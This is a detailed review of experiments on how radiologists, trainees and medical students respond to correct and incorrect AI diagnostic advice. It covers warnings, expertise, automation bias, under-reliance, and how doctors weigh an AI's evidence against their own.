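Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the same repeated disclaimer worked better on the logic questions than on the jars. Perhaps this is because people can check an argument about a logic question by rereading it, but can't see the beans in the middle of a jar. A warning may help only when people have some way to act on it. That would fit the results of Peters and Scharlau, whose participants had little to go on besides a general impression of each picture. It would also give experts an advantage,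 since they know more ways to check. But none of these researchers tested the idea directly.

A repeated warning may also lose its effect. Both teams that repeated their disclaimers expected this, and Bo, Wan and Anderson compare it to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Their participants typically finished in under ten minutes, too soon to tire of a warning. A radiologist might see the same warning thousands of times a year, and it would be unnecessary on most scans if the AI was good.

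Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a warning in an experiment with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three written cases. They then saw feedback, presented as coming from ChatGPT, that always argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. A randomly chosen half of the students also saw a prominent warning with the feedback, saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

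The students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The trial was too small to rule out that the warning halved or doubled the odds of a change. But there was also little reliance for the warning to reduce, since these students gave the advice about half as much weight as people in earlier research had given to advice in general. The researchers suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning added nothing.

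These students may have shown automation neglect, in which case more suspicion would have been unhelpful. But the trial can't show whether they were right to resist the advice so strongly, because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses. It measured how far students followed advice, not how well they judged it.

It also matters whether people who are warned check the advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people respond to AI errors, classifies both this trial and the experiment with logic questions and jars as measuring reliance but not verification. When a warning fails, such studies can't show whether people ignored it or checked the advice and still couldn't tell that it was wrong.

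### Radiologists who watched a critical video

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tried to influence the attitudes of 92 practising radiologists, about two thirds of them from Iran and the rest from Europe. Each radiologist examined the same 15 mammograms and scored each breast from 1 to 5 on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists could click a button to see scores presented as an AI's, and did so for 84% of the mammograms. The researchers had written these scores themselves and made 8 of the 30 wrong, usually by one point.

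One part of the study was about explanations of the AI's advice. In the other part, one group of radiologists first watched a video in which authorities on medical AI described its strengths, a second watched one about its pitfalls, a third watched one about both, and a fourth watched nothing. The video about both was included to test whether an ambivalent attitude might work best.

The radiologists' errors did not differ significantly between these four groups. Whether the AI's advice was right mattered far more. Across the whole study, radiologists gave the correct score 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that a general message about AI had less influence than the image and the advice in front of the radiologist.

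The study could have missed an effect of the videos, because it divided 92 radiologists among seven groups, about 13 per group, and only a large effect was likely to show up. The researchers also compared the video groups on overall error and did not report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice within each group. If the critical video led radiologists to reject more wrong advice but also more right advice, the two effects could have cancelled out.

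There is a slight hint that less favourable attitudes towards AI cause under-reliance. In about a quarter of the cases where radiologists scored a breast too low, they had seen a correct score from the AI and gone below it. Radiologists who had not watched the favourable video made 96% of these mistakes, but they made up six of the seven groups, so we would expect about 86% even if the videos had no effect.

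Specific information about an AI might help where a general message does not. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, gave 20 Dutch radiologists a tutorial on what an AI for lung scans could do and where it tended to fail, with examples of harmless spots it had flagged and nodules it had missed. Half of the radiologists also answered questions about the AI's limits and received feedback on their understanding.

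Both versions of the tutorial improved the radiologists' understanding of the AI. But when the radiologists then read seven scans each, the two groups changed their assessments in response to the AI's advice about equally often. Every radiologist had received a tutorial, so the experiment can't show whether a tutorial was better than none. It suggests only that active reflection added little to being told about the pitfalls, and with ten radiologists in each group, it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

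None of these studies gave the same warning to both experts and novices. Peters and Scharlau showed that a mild warning does little for novices. The studies of radiologists found no sign that experts respond better, but they can't rule this out because they were too small and reported too little about right and wrong advice separately.

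## Does experience protect radiologists from wrong AI advice?

Experience partly protects radiologists. In most experiments, wrong AI advice misled experienced readers less than it did beginners, but it still misled them, sometimes badly. In one analysis of mammogram readings, computer prompts did the most harm to the best readers.

To study this, researchers show radiologists scans with a known diagnosis, along with an AI's opinion of each one, and make sure that some of the opinions are wrong. They can invent the errors or choose scans that a real AI has misread. They then compare radiologists with different amounts of experience.

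Some of these experiments only compare decisions made with wrong advice to decisions made with right advice. This difference overstates the harm from wrong advice because it also includes the benefit of right advice. Other experiments also have radiologists read the scans without an AI, so they measure the harm directly.

### Mammograms with invented advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment with 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. Each radiologist scored 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale and saw a suggested score that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

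| Radiologists | Correct scores when the AI was right | Correct scores when the AI was wrong | Average bias when the AI's score was too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI suggested the right score. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct score more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still got most of these mammograms wrong. They were also less likely to follow suggested scores that were too high.

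It's unclear how much of this the AI caused. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists working without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult, and an inexperienced radiologist might have scored several wrongly even without AI. The very experienced group could then have done better because they were better at reading mammograms, without being any more suspicious of the AI.

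If the rates in the table held across the 40 test mammograms, the very experienced radiologists got roughly 71% right and the inexperienced ones roughly 62%. Copying the AI every time would have got 70% right, so even the very experienced radiologists did only about as well as the AI alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, notes that this error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway radiologists at every level of experience, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens in a hospital.

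### False alarms on brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had radiologists read 20 scans both with and without a commercial AI that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst (*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*). The study used the AI's own mistakes. On 10 of the scans, the AI had raised at least one false alarm, usually by marking a harmless loop or widening in a blood vessel.

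The nine participants were three residents (doctors still training as radiologists) with at most a year's experience of brain imaging, three qualified radiologists, and three qualified neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain and nervous system. They rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (aneurysm certainly present). The two readings of each scan were at least four weeks apart.

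The residents gave the falsely marked spots the lowest rating in 19 of 30 readings (63.3%) without the AI, but in only 7 (23.3%) with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the AI, compared with 9 without it. The neuroradiologists gave the lowest rating 19 times both with and without the AI. The qualified radiologists went from 18 to 14 with the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

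Although the residents and neuroradiologists started from the same figure, the residents may have been worse at judging these spots, not just more easily swayed by the AI. A resident may have rated an artery as normal without noticing the odd-looking spot. Once the AI pointed it out, the resident had to decide what it was, which takes knowledge that residents are still acquiring.

The residents also had good reason to rely on the AI, because they found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. With the AI, they correctly cleared 66% of the patients who had no aneurysm, down from 81%, though the study was too small to be sure of that drop.

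The 30 readings in each group came from only three people looking at the same ten false alarms, so one unusually cautious resident could shift the result a lot. The statistical tests treated the readings as independent, which makes the findings look firmer than they are. Two senior neuroradiologists decided which alarms were false, and only one patient had undergone the definitive test. Judging the alarms this way may have favoured the neuroradiologists among the readers.

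Two of the radiologists told the researchers that they would feel compelled to follow up on an AI's finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so recognising a false alarm may not stop an expert from acting on it.

### Trainees, students and radiographers

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that training helps people know which advice to doubt. The study tested 20 radiology residents in Turkey. Ten were in their first three years of training, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging.

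The residents read 15 fictional cases written by ChatGPT. Each case described a patient and her scan findings in words and came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Every case had two versions, one with an estimate that fit the diagnosis and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one. Because the same cases appeared with both kinds of estimate, differences in case difficulty can't explain the results, though they might in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

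The early residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, 77.3% of the time when the AI's estimate fit the case and 45.3% of the time when it was misleading. For the advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The early residents did particularly badly when the AI underestimated a cancer, choosing correctly 48% of the time instead of 92%.

Residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents' median rating was 5 for fitting estimates and 1 for misleading ones, while the early residents' medians were 4 and 3. Nobody had told the advanced residents to be suspicious, yet they focused their distrust on the misleading estimates much more than the early residents did. This supports the claim that expertise affects when people distrust an AI, as well as how well they check it.

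But the task made the errors fairly easy to see. The residents read descriptions of the findings, so they did not have to spot anything on an image. Someone who knew the rules of breast imaging could notice that a harmless-sounding description did not match a high risk of cancer. The misleading estimates differed from those that fit the descriptions by at least 33 percentage points. The residents also answered online without supervision and could have looked things up.

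Residents did not always override the AI when they noticed a problem. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly despite a misleading AI estimate, they still switched to the next step that the estimate implied.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller difference between 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes report on them. Participants looked for fractures and other problems in X-rays of arms and hands, first alone and then with an AI's heat map and diagnosis. The AI had done well on its developers' test images, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in this study.

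When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the radiographers' fell by 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. The radiographers did not simply ignore the AI, because when it was right they gained slightly more than the students did (14.7 points against 13.0). They also said less often that its diagnosis had changed their mind (19% of the time, against 33% for the students).

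Better discernment would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Each participant saw only three examinations, accuracy varied widely from one examination to the next, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly under any condition. Many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones. Trust in the AI fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both groups over the study, so the radiographers' smaller losses do not seem to come from a larger drop in trust.

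### Radiologists who disliked AI advice and followed it anyway

Experts may say that they distrust AI and still fail to catch its mistakes. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) showed this in an experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight chest X-rays with the help of written advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

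The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, while the other doctors' ratings showed no clear difference. But the stated source of the advice had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses. Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, and the drop was similar whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a colleague.

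The radiologists distrusted AI advice across the board, marking it down whether it was right or wrong. The distrust they voiced did not stop them from using the advice. Someone reading the results of a questionnaire about attitudes to AI could easily mistake this distrust for protection against wrong advice.

The same radiologists did show some useful distrust, unrelated to the label. They rated wrong advice well below right advice, and the gap was more than twice as large as for the other doctors. They also resisted wrong advice more often. Of the radiologists, 28% gave the right diagnosis both times the advice was wrong and 28% failed both times, compared with 17% and 42% of the other doctors. These figures imply that radiologists overcame wrong advice about half the time and the other doctors about 38% of the time.

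Gaube and colleagues call doctors who never resisted wrong advice "susceptible" and those who always resisted it "critical". But each doctor received only two pieces of wrong advice, so luck could produce a similar split. If every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each piece, we would expect 25% to resist both and 25% to resist neither, which is close to what happened. This may be why none of the traits the researchers measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who was susceptible.

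### Older software and the strongest readers

The worry that computers might hinder good readers predates modern AI. In the late 1990s, clinics began using computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram so that readers don't miss them. In a British trial, 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without CAD. On average, CAD did not significantly change their accuracy.

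*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) followed this up with a harder set of 60 mammograms. Thirty showed cancer, and CAD had failed to mark at least half of those cancers correctly. Twenty readers from the trial used CAD on this set and caught 52% of the cancers on average.

The researchers had not expected such a poor result and wondered whether the cancers were hard to see, so they gave the same mammograms to 19 other readers without CAD. These readers caught significantly more cancers, and the gap was widest for the cancers that CAD had missed. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, but the group with CAD had 12 radiologists and the group without it had only 6, so weaker qualifications probably don't explain the CAD group's lower score.

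Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, then reanalyzed the original trial to see whether CAD had helped some readers and hindered others, which the average result would not show. They measured each reader's skill without CAD as the share of patients with cancer that reader recalled for more tests minus the share of healthy patients recalled. They rated each cancer's difficulty by how many readers had missed it without CAD.

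CAD raised the detection rate for the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less skilled readers. Among the 6 most skilled readers, it lowered the detection rate for the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 percentage points, or about 13 fewer detections in 90 readings.

One plausible reason is that the best readers were more likely to find difficult cancers without CAD. CAD failed to mark most of these cancers correctly, and weaker readers tended to miss them with or without it. A missing mark could therefore do more harm to skilled readers, by reassuring them when they would otherwise have kept looking.

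Six readers are weak evidence for this conclusion, especially as the researchers chose the cutoff between the groups after seeing the results. Some of the six were probably also a little lucky in the session without CAD that identified them as the best, so we would expect their scores to be lower in any other session. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little influence, because readers' skill scores were not significantly related to their detection of cancers without CAD. But that test came fairly close to significance (p = 0.08), so luck may account for part of the drop.

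In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane recalls that studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the benefit that clinics had assumed when they adopted CAD. Modern AI is much more accurate, but a recent experiment suggests that its omissions can mislead experienced readers in the same way.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

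*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 readers from the British breast screening programme who had a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The researchers chose the set to include 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy patients on whose mammograms it marked something suspicious.

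For cancers that the AI missed, the experienced readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. But when the AI wrongly flagged healthy patients, the same readers correctly cleared 39% of them with the AI, compared with 21% without it.

The difference between false alarms and misses may explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. A false alarm gives an expert something to examine. The neuroradiologists in the aneurysm study could look at a marked spot and recognise a harmless loop. When an AI misses something, there is no mark to examine, and the expert will notice the error only by searching the rest of the image as carefully as they would without the AI. Eye-tracking suggested that the screening readers searched a bit less thoroughly when they looked at the missed cancers, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

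Surprisingly, false alarms made the readers more accurate. A case described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* may help explain why. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a healthy patient's mammogram as suspicious when working alone, but only two did so with the AI, even though the AI had marked three areas. It scored those areas only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance, in which case they were following the AI when they cleared the patient.

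The aneurysm study did not test whether experience helps radiologists catch aneurysms that the software misses, and there are signs that it might not. Many participants assumed the manufacturer had designed the software to catch nearly everything, and worried little about what it might miss.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar but milder effect on three breast radiologists with at least five years' experience. They read 758 mammograms, half of them from patients with cancer, first without an AI and later with one. With the AI, they caught fewer of the 379 cancers (284, down from 307) but cleared more of the 379 healthy patients (326, up from 255). The AI made them less likely to recall patients, whether or not the patients had cancer.

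### Difficult cases and different kinds of experience

Wrong advice does more damage when the image is ambiguous. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists in the first-reader role wrongly dropped their suspicion of cancer in about 10% of readings where they had seen a single worrying sign, such as a lump, and in about 2% where they had seen three or more. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, some of the largest differences between the effects of right and wrong advice came from X-rays with a problem behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often miss problems.

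This helps explain why misleading estimates barely hurt the advanced residents in Turkey, while the very experienced radiologists tested by Dratsch and colleagues did so badly. The residents had a written list of findings that contradicted the AI, while the radiologists had to form their own impression of an image, and a suggested score could sway them when they were unsure.

The studies also measure experience in different ways. Gaube and colleagues compared medical specialities, Rainey and colleagues students with qualified staff, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues stages of training. Povyakalo and colleagues measured how well people read mammograms rather than how experienced they were. Someone can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. The middle group in the aneurysm study had worked in radiology for five years or more but had only two or three years' experience with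 brain imaging. The AI's false alarms may have affected them slightly, so experience with a particular kind of scan may matter more than years in the profession.

Taib and colleagues found that screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience missed many more cancers with an AI's help. This does not contradict the finding that experience helps, because the study had no beginners for comparison. Beginners might have done even worse. Their detection rate might also have fallen less, as it did for the weaker readers with CAD, because they would have caught fewer of those cancers without the AI.

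### Would the same thing happen in a hospital?

In all these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a good AI would be. Participants who notice many mistakes may become warier than they would be at work, so the experiments could understate how much radiologists rely on a system that is nearly always right. They could also overstate it, because people may take less care when no patient can come to harm.

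The distortion is worse for missed findings than for false alarms. Suppose 2% of patients have an aneurysm, which is roughly the actual rate, and an AI detects 95% of aneurysms and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. Among 1,000 patients, it will correctly flag 19, wrongly flag 49, and clear the other 932, only one of whom will have an aneurysm.

A radiologist using this AI would see more false alarms than real ones and get plenty of practice at dismissing them. An experiment in which half the flagged scans are false alarms is therefore fairly realistic. But only one in hundreds of all-clears would be wrong, and the radiologist might never learn that it was. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, by contrast, 14 of the AI's 20 all-clears were wrong. Ordinary experience with an AI may teach radiologists to doubt its alarms but give them almost no chance to learn when to doubt its all-clears.

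The best evidence on the overall effect in practice is reassuring. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 with the standard method. Slightly fewer women in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76), although that difference could be chance. This rate should have been higher with the AI if radiologists had been overlooking many cancers because the AI had not marked them. Some radiologists may still have missed cancers they would have caught without the AI, but any such losses were too small to cancel out what it helped them find.

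## Do radiologists reject AI advice that was right?

Radiologists do reject correct advice from AI, often enough to lose much of its benefit. In a large experiment, an AI outperformed most of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. In a smaller experiment, radiologists who disagreed with an AI usually kept their own answer, and those who kept it were wrong more often than right.

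Under-reliance, or rejecting AI advice that was right, would have been easy to miss in the experiments with planted errors because so much of the advice was wrong. It is easier to see when the AI makes errors at its usual rate and is right more often than the people using it.

### An accurate AI that did not help

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from the records of 324 patients. For each patient, they estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

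The researchers varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 chest X-rays but never received a patient's history, so only the radiologists could use this contextual information. The main results cover two broad X-ray findings, cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

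To decide which answers were right, the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to assess every patient using the X-ray and the patient's history. A condition counted as present if their probability estimates averaged above 50%.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own estimate was even more accurate, so the radiologists could benefit from the AI while still adding useful information of their own.

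Seeing the AI's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average. With only the X-ray, their average error was 0.226, where error is the gap between the probability they gave and the right answer (1 if the condition was present, 0 if it was absent). With the AI's predictions, their error was 0.003 higher, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. But they did not ignore the AI, since their estimates ended up about 18% closer to its predictions.

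Gains on some cases and losses on others had cancelled out. The AI helped when its prediction was confidently negative (a probability below 20% that a condition was present) and hurt when its prediction was uncertain (in the middle of the range). It also helped radiologists who would have been unsure without it and hurt those who would have been confident that a condition was absent.

Clinical history reduced the average error by about 4%, which suggests that radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. But the five specialists who set the standard had also read the history, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers instead used a standard built from participants who had seen only the X-rays. The history also did not make radiologists noticeably better at using the AI, even though contextual information should help an expert spot the AI's mistakes.

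Hostility towards AI doesn't explain these results. Before they started, the radiologists had read about the AI's accuracy and looked at 50 examples of its predictions, and in a survey at the end only 16% thought it was inaccurate. They mostly thought well of the AI but made poor use of it, unlike the radiologists Gaube and colleagues had studied, who disparaged AI advice but used it anyway. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the results either, since offering some of the radiologists in this study a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

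### How much weight did radiologists give the AI?

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out how radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment. They used data from the 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients both with and without the AI, and fitted this formula:

log-odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without the AI)

Odds compare the chance that a condition is present with the chance that it is absent, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Evidence multiplies the odds, and taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. The weight b is how much the radiologist relies on the AI's evidence, and d is how much they rely on their own. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would have b = 1 and d = 1. In this model, automation bias means b is larger than d, and automation neglect means b is smaller than d.

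Radiologists gave their own evidence nearly its full weight (estimated d = 0.88) and the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it should have had (estimated b = 0.26).

Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, close to the rate in this experiment. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the probability at 10%, but the AI's prediction is 90%. Assume for now that the two have independent evidence.

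1. The radiologist's own odds are 1 to 9.
2. The AI's odds are 9 to 1, about 51 times the odds for an average patient. The AI's evidence should therefore multiply the radiologist's odds by 51.
3. This gives odds of 5.7 to 1, or a probability of 85%.
4. With a weight of 0.26, the AI's evidence multiplies the odds by only 2.8. The weight of 0.88 also pulls the radiologist's own odds slightly towards even. The radiologist ends up at 29%.

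The radiologist has raised their estimate from 10% to 29%, closer to the AI's, but still thinks the condition is probably absent when, given the evidence, it is probably present. If the AI is right, this is under-reliance.

These weights assume that the radiologists' stated probabilities are accurate, which may be wrong. A radiologist might write 5% for patients of whom 15% have the condition. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' unaided estimates for errors like this, the weights became 0.60 for the AI's evidence (b) and 0.64 for the radiologists' own (d). The radiologists still gave the AI's evidence less than its full weight, but only slightly less than they gave their own. This weakens the evidence that they neglected the AI relative to their own judgment.

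### Neglecting an AI wastes its advice but need not do harm

Giving an AI too little weight can't by itself explain why the AI made some decisions worse, because a radiologist who makes only this mistake still moves their estimate towards the correct one, though not far enough.

Suppose a radiologist recommends treatment whenever they estimate the probability of disease at above 50%. If the AI's advice moves their estimate from 10% to 29%, their decision stays the same, so the advice neither helps nor harms. If it moves their estimate from 40% to 60%, they now recommend treatment. This is the better choice, because the radiologist moved only part of the way to the correct estimate, which must therefore be above 60%. So whenever the advice changes a decision, the new decision is better, given all the information available to the radiologist and the AI. The advice may still mislead the radiologist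 about a particular patient, but over many patients such changes improve decisions.

Agarwal and colleagues proved this for radiologists who give their own evidence full weight (d = 1). The proof does not strictly cover the estimate of 0.88, though the researchers regard that as close enough. However, a radiologist who gives the AI too much weight can overshoot the correct estimate and change a decision that was right.

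If blanket distrust only made radiologists give an AI's advice less weight, they would waste good advice but do no worse than without the AI, though they could still do worse than the AI alone. The harm on uncertain cases must therefore have another cause.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues identified a second mistake, which they call signal dependence neglect. Radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Both assessments came from the same X-ray, so the radiologist had already taken into account much of what the AI detected.

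Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and thinks there is a 50% chance that the patient has the condition. The AI detects the same shadow and predicts a 30% chance. The probability for an average patient is 15%, so the AI's prediction, taken by itself, is a reason to think the condition more likely. A radiologist who added it to their own evidence at full weight would raise their estimate from 50% to 71%. With the weights estimated in the experiment, they would raise it to 56%.

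Raising the estimate would make sense if the AI had found separate evidence of disease. But if both were responding to the same shadow, the radiologist has counted it twice. The AI rated that shadow as less worrying than the radiologist did, so the radiologist should probably lower their estimate. Giving the AI less weight makes the error smaller but still moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

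The radiologists' estimates show this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who did not, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. A model in which radiologists both underweighted the AI and counted evidence twice fitted their estimates much better than models in which they allowed for the overlap between their evidence and the AI's. This was still true after the correction to their stated probabilities, so double counting is the better supported of the two mistakes.

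The researchers used their statistical estimates to sort the assessments by what double counting should do.

| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as independent | Share of assessments | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence points the right way and does not look stronger than it is | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| The evidence points the right way but looks stronger than it is | 52.4% | +0.032 |
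| The evidence points the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

In the last group, combining the evidence correctly would have reduced the error by 0.085. The AI's advice in these cases contained useful information, but the radiologists took it to mean the opposite.

Discernment therefore requires a radiologist to notice when an AI's answer looks wrong and to judge whether it adds anything to what they have already seen. The second task is hard when the AI gives only a probability, because the radiologist can't tell whether that number is based on the shadow they noticed or on something else.

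The formula describes the radiologists' estimates fairly well, but they may not reason this way. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. They changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a belief they held confidently, whereas the type of formula used for the radiologists predicts relatively small changes in those cases. Two other rules fitted their answers better. The participants were lay people who saw a verdict ("more likely over 21") rather than a probability, so the result may not apply to radiologists. Still, it is a reason to treat b and d as summaries of behaviour rather than descriptions of how people think.

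### Should radiologists and AI divide the cases?

If radiologists use an AI badly, a hospital might do better not to show it to them for some cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether each X-ray should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI. The assignment depended on the AI's prediction, the cost of a missed diagnosis, and the cost of a radiologist's time, which they set at $10 per patient.

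For cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases should go to a radiologist, up to about 51%, but the radiologist should see the AI's prediction in only a few of them.

When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, seeing its prediction improved the radiologists' estimates, but the AI alone was more accurate. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, and seeing its prediction made their estimates worse. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they were shown the AI's predictions.

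If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist working with the AI. Training that corrected their mistakes would therefore remove much of the reason for the recommendation to separate them from the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a similar theoretical argument that the best arrangement depends on how good the AI is, how far its information overlaps with the human's, and whether the human allows for that overlap.

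The gains from dividing cases may be modest. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tests another method of assigning cases, using data from 159 of the same radiologists. Even when the radiologists' time was free, the method improved on the best single arrangement for all cases by 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. When their time was expensive enough, the method assigned every case to the AI.

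The case for leaving X-rays to the AI also depends on using the five specialists' average opinion as the standard. This is reasonable because most of these conditions have no definitive test, but the average can be wrong about a patient. When the researchers used the other participants' assessments as the standard instead, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. That standard may favour the participants, because they could share mistakes, just as the original may favour whoever reads X-rays as the five specialists do. Showing radiologists the AI's output did not produce a large average improvement under any standard the researchers tried.

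CheXpert is also an academic system from 2019. A newer AI would probably be uncertain less often, which would change how many cases should go to a radiologist. But radiologists might still count evidence twice, because the AI's evidence would overlap with theirs when both look at the same image.

AI support sometimes helps radiologists. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports that it made them more accurate and improved their self-calibration. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment is unusually large for this field, but it tested one AI on one type of scan.

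### Prostate scans and too many overrides

In a smaller experiment, *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded what eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy did each time they disagreed with an AI. The radiologists looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans, a difficult task on which even experienced radiologists often disagree. Biopsies or surgery had established which patients had cancer, so the right answers did not depend on other radiologists' opinions.

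Each radiologist diagnosed 75 patients, 23 of whom had cancer. They gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's, then made a final decision. Their average accuracy rose from 63.2% before seeing the AI's diagnosis to 66.2% after. The AI alone was right for 69.3% of the patients, so on average the radiologists would have done slightly better by copying it.

On average, a radiologist initially disagreed with the AI on about 22.6 of the 75 patients. The radiologist switched to the AI's answer for 4.6 of these and was then right 78.4% of the time. For the other 18, the radiologist kept their own answer and was right 44.4% of the time. Since there were only two possible answers, the AI was right in the remaining 55.6% of those 18 cases.

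The published totals for all eight radiologists show how well they chose when to switch.

| When the first diagnosis differed from the AI's | The AI was right (109 readings) | The AI was wrong (72 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| **The radiologist switched to the AI's answer** | 29 | 8 |
| **The radiologist kept their own answer** | 80 | 64 |

When the radiologists disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 27% of the cases where it was right and 11% of those where it was wrong. They were more than twice as likely to follow correct advice as incorrect advice, which shows discernment, but they still rejected 73% of the correct advice they disagreed with.

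Across all 600 readings, the radiologists overrode about 35% of the AI's errors and 20% of its right answers. These figures include a few readings where a radiologist first agreed with the AI and then changed their mind. The radiologists were about 1.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. Because the AI was right on 69% of the patients, that ratio had to exceed about 2.3 for the overrides to improve accuracy.

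Chen and colleagues describe the problem as under-reliance, which is correct but incomplete. If the radiologists had always switched to the AI's answer, they would have gained 16 right answers in 600 readings, whereas switching only when the AI was right would have gained them 88 and brought their accuracy to 81%. Nobody could choose that well, but the comparison suggests that getting better at telling when the AI was right would have helped them more than simply following it more often.

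### Two kinds of override

Radiologists may have had good reason to override the AI more often than accuracy alone would justify, because missing a cancer is worse than ordering a needless biopsy. Chen and colleagues note that radiologists tend to send suspicious cases for biopsy to avoid missing anything. We can use the study's figures to check whether this caution helped.

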